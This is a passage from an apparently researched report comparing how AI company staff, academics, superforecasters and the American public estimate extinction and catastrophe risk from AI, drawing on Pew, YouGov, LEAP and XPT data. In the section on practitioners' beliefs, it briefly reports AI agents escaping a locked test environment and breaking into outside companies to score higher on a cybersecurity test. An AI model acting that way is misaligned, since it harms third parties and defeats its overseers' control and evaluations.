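The AI experts expected slightly faster progress than economists and superforecasters, and the public gave the rapid scenario the highest probability. Karger and colleagues merged company staff with policy researchers in most of their analyses, so these averages don't show what company staff alone expected. The experts' combined average of 16% for rapid progress does limit how far the two groups could have differed. If the 25 policy researchers had averaged only 10%, the 27 company staff would have averaged about 22%. Company staff would then have been above the other groups, but still far from confident that rapid progress was coming.

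The 27 may also be unrepresentative of their industry. Karger and colleagues sent about 2,200 invitations, roughly 450 to staff at the companies behind the leading models and the rest to staff at heavily funded AI startups. Only 30 people completed the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. People working long hours for high salaries at a leading developer may have been the least likely to accept. Karger and colleagues warn that their results describe the people they recruited and may miss those in the industry who expect the fastest progress. Even the larger LEAP panel began with only 20 industry members, from five leading companies.

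These results seem to conflict with the interviews, in which company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research, but someone can hold both views. The rapid scenario required robots that can assist in any home or factory by 2030, and a researcher who expects computer-based research to be automated may think such robots will take much longer. The results may also differ because the interviewers sought out people who had written or thought about self-improving AI.

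Differences of this size in expected speed could explain only a little of the disagreement about risk. If everyone accepted the LEAP experts' median forecasts for a global catastrophe (2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress) and disagreed only about speed, the averages in the table would put the AI experts' overall estimate 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points above the superforecasters'. The exact gap would depend on how dangerous moderate progress would be. Among the summit attendees, people who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and timing accounted for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

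Disagreement about what AI would do once it arrived may matter more than disagreement about when it will arrive. For the rapid scenario, the AI experts' median forecast of economic growth in the late 2040s was 5.3% a year, against 3.5% for economists. Karger and colleagues also found that, among AI experts, disagreement about the effects of a given level of progress made up 14% of the total variation in growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about the pace of progress made up 0.5%. Most of the rest was each forecaster's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues didn't ask for a probability of extinction, so it is only a guess that differences in risk estimates also come more from disagreement about AI's effects than about its pace.

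### People who build with AI elsewhere

Most industry practitioners don't work for a leading developer. They are programmers who add AI to a bank's software, engineers who train small models for a factory, or managers who decide what to buy. None of the surveys described so far provides representative data on how likely these practitioners think extinction is.

The closest evidence on industry practitioners covers groups that only partly overlap with them. Many of the people in YouGov's poll who had ever worked in technology have probably never built anything with AI. The industry researchers in the ESPAI and UCL surveys had published papers, which most software developers never do.

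Claims about what "AI engineers think" or "tech executives believe" therefore need to be checked against who answered the survey. A poll of executives about AI risk may concern lawsuits, errors or data leaks at their own firms, which have little to do with extinction. To fill the gap, a pollster would need to sample staff from a broad range of companies and job types, and ask them about the same outcome over the same period as in the surveys of researchers and the public.

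### Competing explanations of what practitioners believe

Company researchers themselves tend to cite their closeness to the systems as the explanation. One told Field and colleagues that people inside the leading companies had watched AI improve year after year, and that the arguments against further progress had "turned out to be false". If such experience raised estimates of extinction risk, industry researchers should give higher estimates than academics, but they didn't in Grace and colleagues' survey. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the survey's "industry" group includes many people with no access to unreleased models.

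Financial interest could push beliefs in either direction. Employees who own shares gain if investors think AI will soon be enormously powerful, and lose if governments decide it is too dangerous to sell. Some of the more sceptical interviewees said companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do, because they answer to investors. This would help explain why company staff see a clear path to automated research, but not why more than a thousand of them asked for tools to slow it down. The statement is some evidence that many staff don't simply believe what suits their employer, though not strong evidence, since supporting the development of such tools has little effect on a company until a government uses them. Academics have incentives too. One interviewee said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion in universities risk being "derided for being a bit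 of a crackpot".

Familiarity with AI failures can raise or lower concern, depending on the failure. Someone who watches AI make basic mistakes every day may doubt that it could ever threaten humanity. When asked about misconceptions in the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, one expert wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Failures of control are more likely to cause alarm. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later. The incident may have encouraged people to sign, but nobody polled the same employees before and after it. The organisers may well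 have started before it became public, since the list had over 1,100 names by the day of publication.

Practitioners may also differ from other researchers because they have spent more time on the arguments. All the current company staff in the interviews described regular discussions at work about AI that improves itself, while academics often said they had given it little thought. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher estimates, which fits this explanation. But the people at a leading developer who discuss the arguments most are often also closest to the systems, so comparing them with academics can't separate the effect of discussing the arguments from that of working closely with the systems. Some interviewees said that "deep believers" leave academia to join the companies, in which case the difference may have existed before they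 arrived.

Existing data don't show which of these explanations matters most, partly because their effects may cancel out. Closeness to the systems might raise estimates while financial interest lowers them, leaving industry and academic researchers with the same median. A better test could survey the same researchers as they move between universities and companies, using the same question each time and recording each person's access to unreleased models, financial stake and time spent on arguments about AI risk.

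According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Two employees who both answer 10% may mean different things, because one may have worked through a chain of events while the other picked a number that felt neither negligible nor likely.

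## Opinion polls of the public, and the Pew comparison with experts

Pollsters survey the public about AI far more often than they survey company staff, but they rarely put the same questions to experts. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked both groups in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. The findings show how much more worried the public is than experts about AI's effects in general, but they do not cover extinction.

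### How Pew found its experts

For its survey of AI experts, the Pew Research Center listed 8,377 people living in the United States who had presented or published at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 1,013 completed the survey, a response rate of 12%. The first 600 invitations brought very few replies, so Pew waited for the autumn term to begin, rewrote the invitation and added a $25 gift card.

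The 21 conferences included trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit, meetings on ethics and government, and NeurIPS, where ESPAI also found respondents. Pew's "experts" therefore include people who build AI, sell it or study its social effects. But two-thirds worked at a college or university, and only 21% at a private company. Three-quarters were men, and 40% were students.

The public sample came from a panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random. About 91% of the panel members invited to this survey answered it, but Pew puts the overall response rate at 3%, counting people who refused to join the panel or later dropped out. This overall rate is lower than the rate for experts. Weighting can partly correct for nonresponse, but nobody has the population figures needed to weight AI experts. Pew therefore left their answers unweighted, and McClain and colleagues warn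 that the expert results represent only those who responded.

### Experts are much more positive

McClain and colleagues found large gaps on almost every question about whether AI will do good:

| | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years will be negative | 15% | 35% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
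| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |

About a third of the public expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, another third expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 16% weren't sure, so the public was less hostile than the second row might suggest.

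Some of the gap comes from the experts' demographics. Men are more positive about AI than women among both experts and the public, and most of the experts were men. But if half of the experts had been women, the share expecting a positive effect would have fallen only from 56% to about 50%. Half of the experts were Asian. Among the public, Asian adults were the most positive demographic group that Pew reported, but only 31% of them expected a positive effect.

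The experts were more positive about AI than the public, though they also rated its abilities more highly. Asked about AI as it was in 2024, 51% of experts said it would drive people around better than a professional driver, compared with 19% of the public. Experts were also more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%). In arguments about extinction, people who expect more capable AI usually expect more danger, but most of Pew's experts seem to have associated greater ability with greater benefit, perhaps because they had benefited from AI themselves. Nearly all had used a chatbot, and 61% of those users found it extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of users among the public.

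The gap isn't only American: the UCL survey found a similar one between researchers and the British public.

The Pew results don't show how likely the experts thought extinction was. In ESPAI, many researchers who expected good outcomes overall still gave an extremely bad one at least a 5% chance, so the Pew results don't conflict with ESPAI's 5% median.

### Where the two groups agree

Experts and the public gave similar answers about control and regulation of AI. In both groups, majorities wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives (57% of experts and 55% of the public) and worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Yet 53% of experts and 62% of the public had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well. Similarly, 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

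About two-thirds of both the public and the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. The groups differed more over job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of experts, and over the loss of human connection, which highly concerned 57% of the public and 37% of experts. The experts expected larger benefits than the public did, but many of them still worried about harm and didn't trust the institutions responsible for preventing it.

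### Differences among the experts

Men and women differed more among the experts than among the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a gap of 27 percentage points. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected this, a gap of 10 points. Female experts were still more positive than men in the general population.

Experts at companies and universities differed less on AI's effects than on whether to trust companies with it. The Pew Research Center reports that 63% of experts at private companies expected a positive effect, compared with 55% of those at universities. But only 39% of company experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of university experts. Company staff may know more about the precautions their employers take, or they may think better of employers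 who pay them. Pew's data can't separate these explanations. Only about 210 of the experts worked at companies of any kind, so the results show little about staff at the leading AI developers.

### What the 2026 polls asked about human survival

By September 2026, several American pollsters were asking the public directly about the threat to humanity from AI. Their results differ widely, largely because they asked different questions.

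Public First polled 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune, the question was about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. In total, 63% chose one of the three answers from "moderate" to "almost certain", a figure that some reports rounded up to two-thirds. Around 15% of respondents were in neither this group nor the group who saw little or no risk, presumably because they weren't sure.

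On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This is a much broader category than extinction, since it includes an AI system injuring one person. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it.

The Quinnipiac University Poll, published on 30 September, asked respondents how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

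The polling company YouGov has asked a similar question since 2023. Respondents say how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in 2026.

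These results and the poll that Jain reported show how far the shares can differ:

| Poll | Date | Respondents | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Public First | September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
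| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

### Why "likely", "moderate risk" and "concerned" give different shares

Pollsters can get different results from people with the same beliefs, depending on whether they ask about likelihood, risk or concern. If every American thought there was a 10% chance that AI would eventually destroy humanity, few would call that likely, but most might call it a moderate risk, given what is at stake, and nearly all might be at least somewhat concerned.

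Real opinions vary much more than this, but the three 2026 results in the table follow the same order. The share was lowest for "likely", higher for "at least a moderate risk" and highest for "concerned". The words "could potentially" probably raised Quinnipiac's figure further. The three polls also differed in date and sample, so it isn't clear how much of the 46-point range comes from wording.

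"Likely" has no stable meaning in polls either. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, about twice the share in Jain's poll roughly eight months later. Opinion probably didn't change that much, since Pew's measure of general concern about AI barely moved between June 2025 and June 2026. The gap more plausibly comes from differences in the answer options, the sample or the preceding questions. For example, many people who would choose "somewhat likely" may hesitate to choose "likely".

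An earlier poll shows how loosely people use such words. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how likely each of nine things was to wipe out humanity. Seventy per cent called nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to do so, 62% an act of God, 44% AI and 25% an alien invasion. The first two figures add up to 132%, so at least 32% must have chosen both. Those people can't consistently have thought each cause more likely than not, because only one of them could wipe out humanity. Many respondents seem to have used "somewhat likely" to mean something closer to "conceivable".

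The answers a poll offers affect responses on policy in the same way. In the Public First poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four positions; 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Many people who support a pause when the alternative is to continue may want something in between.

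Few polls ask about risk within a set period. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50. Even fewer polls ask for a numerical probability, and most of the public's numerical forecasts come from panels such as LEAP.

### From "moderate risk" to "terrified"

Respondents to the Public First poll judged the size of a risk, but some news coverage reported their answers as fear. Landymore's headline was "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the milder word "fear" for the same result. People can see a moderate risk of something, such as a house fire, without being afraid of it.

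The 63% majority also includes the 26% who saw a moderate risk, the mildest of the three answers counted. Without them, the share falls to 37%, which is still a large minority. That is close to the 38% in Quinnipiac's poll who were very concerned, probably the closest answer to "terrified" in either survey.

The public appears calmer in polls that ask about feelings. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI. Of these, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". However, YouGov asked about AI in general, and months before the September news. Some people may also feel cautious about the technology they use today and frightened of what could follow it.

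### How much September's news may have mattered

The September polls followed an unusual run of alarming news, including calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. Quinnipiac presented its results as a response to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. If the news had caused most of the concern, the results might be a poor measure of what Americans usually believe.

The October 2025 YouGov result suggests that much of the concern predates the news. Anyone who thinks AI is somewhat likely to destroy humanity should also see at least a moderate risk of it. If 53% held the first view in 2025, one would expect at least 53% to choose "moderate" or higher in September 2026 even without the news, so the news would account for at most 10 points of Public First's 63%. But the effect could be much larger if the baseline is Jain's 27% from the summer, and neither earlier poll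 used Public First's wording. The comparison therefore shows that a majority could already have been alarmed before September, but it can't establish how many people the news persuaded.

Broader attitudes offer better evidence, because pollsters have repeated the same questions. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans about excitement and concern six times:

| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Summer 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
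|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

The figures changed most between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after the release of ChatGPT. They have stayed almost level since then, even though AI has improved a great deal. However, the share of people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

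General attitudes don't seem to have changed much in September either. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its result in March. In a May poll by The Economist and YouGov, 71% said that AI was developing too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% said the same (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The lower figure isn't good evidence of a fall, because different organisations ran the two polls. But if the news had caused a surge in general alarm, the September figure should probably have been higher.

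Beliefs about extinction may respond more to news. In Britain, YouGov has asked people since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016. In 2023, after prominent researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk with pandemics and nuclear war, YouGov (2023) found a sudden 10-point increase and linked it to the headlines. ChatGPT was spreading around the same time, so the headlines may not explain the whole increase. Still, a similar rise in America in September 2026 would fit both this precedent and the limit suggested by the October 2025 result.

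Direct experience may change opinion more than warnings do. The Argument, the magazine that published Jain's poll, reports that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This fits Jain's view that people respond to a danger once they see its effects in their own lives.

### Party, age and familiarity

In 2023, YouGov found that similar shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

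National figures from the intervening years suggest that concern didn't rise steadily. It was 46% in April 2023 and 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. In late 2024 it was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reported on a survey that asked 1,110 adults almost the same question. National concern must have risen again by 2026, unless moderates were far less worried that year than either liberals or conservatives.

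Other polls show a smaller political gap. In the Public First poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. AP-NORC found a wider split over speed: about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and opposed a slowdown, so some Republicans may be following his lead and some Democrats reacting against it. But conservatives' concern about extinction hasn't fallen since 2023, so his position doesn't appear to have reassured them.

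Politics seems to explain less when a survey covers a wider range of worries. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, compared Americans' concern about 16 possible problems with AI. It found no statistically significant link between political alignment and overall concern, and its model of people's characteristics explained only 8% of the variation. This doesn't rule out a link for extinction alone, the worry YouGov measured. In Britain, too, people's views of AI's benefits and drawbacks were linked to their political orientation, according to Perez and Dutta's (2025) analysis for the British Social Attitudes survey.

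Age differences in concern about AI may be changing. In Pew's 2024 survey, 59% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those under 30. In September 2026, AP-NORC found more concern about the speed of AI among people under 30 than among people aged 60 or older. Pew and AP-NORC asked different questions, but Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

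Americans who use AI more or say they know more about it tend to worry more about extinction, even though Pew's experts were positive about AI. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the late-2024 survey, 36% of all respondents were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave higher estimates in ESPAI. These comparisons don't show that knowledge causes worry, because frequent users may be younger or follow the news more closely, and worried people may read more about AI. But they are evidence against the idea that the public fears extinction mainly because it doesn't understand the technology.

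### Where extinction ranks among the public's worries

A large share of the public worries about extinction, but more people worry about other harms. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about the effects of technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. In YouGov's 2023 survey, fewer people thought AI was likely to cause extinction than any other listed cause except a global inability to have children and an alien invasion.

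When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Misuse could also cause extinction, for instance through an engineered virus, so the 33% doesn't measure how many people fear extinction most.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines turn on humanity, and said he didn't know where AI would end up.

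In ESPAI, AI researchers gave a similar ranking, with misinformation well ahead of the usual extinction scenario. Researchers and the public therefore disagree much more about how much good AI will do than about whether extinction should be the top concern.

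## Forecasting panels that put the same questions to several groups

The public is the most worried group in opinion polls, but on forecasting panels it gives the lowest probability of a disaster caused by AI. The organisers define an event and ask every group for the probability that it will happen by a set date, so the answers are directly comparable. They also ask people to explain their forecasts, and some pay for accuracy.

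### How a panel differs from a poll

Pew asked whether AI would have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, but nobody will be able to mark the answers right or wrong because people will still disagree about what counts as positive. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid this problem in LEAP. Each question comes with rules for deciding later what happened, called resolution criteria, and usually with background data. For quantities such as the share of working hours that involve AI, participants give low, middle and high estimates, which show how unsure they are.

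In LEAP's first three waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. LEAP participants also wrote 1.7 million words of explanation. Pew aims for its surveys to take ten to fifteen minutes.

The institute pays experts up to $2,000 a year for taking part and members of the public $8 per survey, with extra prizes for accurate forecasts. It uses proper scoring rules, under which people expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. A well-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, it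 is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. If she says 50% to be safe, it is 0.25, which is also worse than 0.21.

Prizes can't do the same for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect them. Even forecasts about lesser catastrophes by 2100 won't be scored for decades. Murphy and colleagues plan to check whether people who forecast well over short periods hold different views about the long run. That would help only if skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting.

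### Who is on the panel

The original panel had 339 experts, counting everyone who completed at least one of the first three waves in 2025. Of these, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. Murphy and colleagues looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and staff who had contributed to leading models. Most of the policy experts came from 17 organisations, including Brookings, RAND and the Future of Life Institute.

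Industry staff were the hardest to recruit. Murphy and colleagues listed 1,640 possible participants from industry, and 57 took part (about 3%). From policy, 96 of 881 took part (11%). They later moved some people between categories to reflect their current jobs, which is why the panel has more than 57 industry members. Employees of the top AI developers made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, at 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents.

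Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and their main results hardly changed. This suggests that the imbalances had little effect on the answers in those waves, but the questions were mostly about AI's progress and use. Ties to effective altruism could matter more on questions about catastrophe.

The panel also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been especially active in the institute's earlier studies, which often lasted several weeks. The institute weights their answers to match the population, but the group has more practice at forecasting than most poll respondents.

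### The 2026 forecasts of disaster

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall probability of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The causes that forecasters mentioned most were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Most of these causes don't require an AI system with goals of its own, and a sufficiently expensive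 cyberattack would count even if nobody died. The 62% is therefore weak evidence about how many experts accept the usual arguments for extinction.

Experts gave far lower probabilities for a global catastrophe, which would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The institute published their overall forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), alongside forecasts by AI models. The table sets them beside the forecasts for slow and rapid progress to 2030:

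| Median expert forecast of a global catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| With no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall forecast of 5% by 2100 fits the conditional forecasts reasonably well. In 2025 the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, although titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably misread that question. With those weights, the risk under moderate progress would have to be about 4% for the total to be 5%, and 4% lies between the slow and rapid forecasts, as it should. The sum is approximate because it combines medians with averages.

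Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to impose protections.

The experts' median estimate for a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 10%, twice the figure for AI alone. The institute also calculated AI's share of each respondent's total, and the median share was 67% for rapid progress and about 30% for slow progress. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in so much else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought that dangers unrelated to AI were also substantial.

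The remaining questions in Wave 9 covered less extreme harms and how governments might respond. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Under rapid progress, experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. They expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 under rapid progress and $46 billion under slow progress, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025.

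The institute's summary of Wave 9 doesn't break down the risk forecasts by occupation. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar forecasts, with few statistically significant differences, though each group was small enough for a moderate difference to go unnoticed. Individual experts disagreed a great deal on those questions, and their occupations would have been little help in predicting their forecasts. A quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%.

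### Why the public gives the lowest probability

The public's figure of 35% is lower than those from experts and superforecasters, but someone who sees a one-in-three chance of a major AI disaster still has good reason to tell a pollster that she is concerned.

The public also expects AI to improve more slowly. Before asking about disasters, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. People who expect slower progress have a reason to expect fewer disasters, because less capable AI would probably control less of the infrastructure whose failure experts worry about. This link is an inference, since the institute didn't test whether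 the two sets of answers are correlated.

Careless answers could also have made the public's forecasts differ from the experts'. Murphy and colleagues checked for this by comparing members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group systematically expected more progress than the other, which is some evidence that carelessness doesn't explain why the public expects less progress than experts do.

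The public expects less from AI and is also less positive about it. In the spring of 2026, 42% of the public on the panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Superforecasters were the most positive about AI overall, but they also gave the highest probability of a major disaster. Someone can expect both, since AI could cure diseases and also cause an expensive failure in the power grid.

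These results also suggest that the panel's public differs from the public in opinion polls. Pew asked about the same 20-year effect in 2024, and only 17% of the public expected it to be positive, 25 percentage points below the share on the panel. The experts' figures were almost identical, at 56% in Pew's survey and 57.5% on the panel. General opinion hardly moved between 2024 and 2026, so a real change that large in the public's views is unlikely. The difference between the public's figures may come from the answer options or from the type of person who enjoys long forecasting surveys. If the panel's public is unusually comfortable with technology, people in general might give a higher figure than 35%.

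The 35% shows only that the public is the least alarmed group about the smaller event. Its position could be different for a global catastrophe, for which the institute's summary gives the experts' forecasts but not the public's. The public's numerical forecasts can also depend on the answer format. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this by asking some people for percentages and others for odds.

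### The 2022 tournament and its short-range forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers recruited some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk, and rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Superforecasters and experts still disagreed at the end about the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts.

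The ratio between experts' and superforecasters' estimates was largest for the most extreme outcomes. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, about twice the superforecasters' 9%. For extinction from any cause, experts gave 6% and superforecasters 1%, a ratio of six to one. For extinction caused by AI, the ratio was about eight to one.

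AI experts in the tournament put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, more than double the 5% that LEAP experts gave in 2026. The tournament's figure comes from specialists in AI, while LEAP's experts also include many economists and policy researchers, so the difference doesn't show that experts became less worried as AI improved.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually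 happened on three tests of language models:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave each of the three results at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. That is a reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress, but the results are not independent evidence, because language models improved faster than people expected and this would have raised all three scores together.

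LEAP forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who has long argued that advanced AI may arrive soon, found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, followed by experts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median LEAP expert had expected AI to score 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public 50%. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

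AI researchers who publish at conferences were no better at forecasting progress in mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 ESPAI wave, their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems less than two years after the survey. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, and most correctly expected AI to have no large effect on growth or employment by 2026.

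Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. The institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 means a technology of the decade and 8 means a technology of the century. Among people who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. Superforecasters' average was still slightly lower than the experts', but they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks two years sooner.

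These errors have a limited effect on the risk forecasts. If experts had known that progress would be rapid, their median for a global catastrophe by 2100 would presumably have been around 10% instead of 5%, a large increase but still well short of the near certainty that some people express. A sceptic who was wrong about mathematics tests may still be right that killing a tenth of humanity is very difficult. But people who have repeatedly underestimated what AI can do may also underestimate what it could do once it surpasses humans, in which case their risk forecasts that assume rapid progress would also be too low.

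In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting skill, and in September the institute also began to publish forecasts by AI models. The median of four leading models put an AI-caused global catastrophe at 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, compared with 2% and 5% among LEAP experts. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their answers aren't an independent check on human opinion, because they learned from human writing, which includes many arguments about AI risk. Like the superforecasters, they have shown their skill only on questions that resolve soon.

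### Twenty-two people who kept disagreeing

After the tournament, the institute asked the 22 concerned experts and sceptics described earlier to spend weeks working through their disagreement. At the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20% among the concerned experts and 0.12% among the sceptics.

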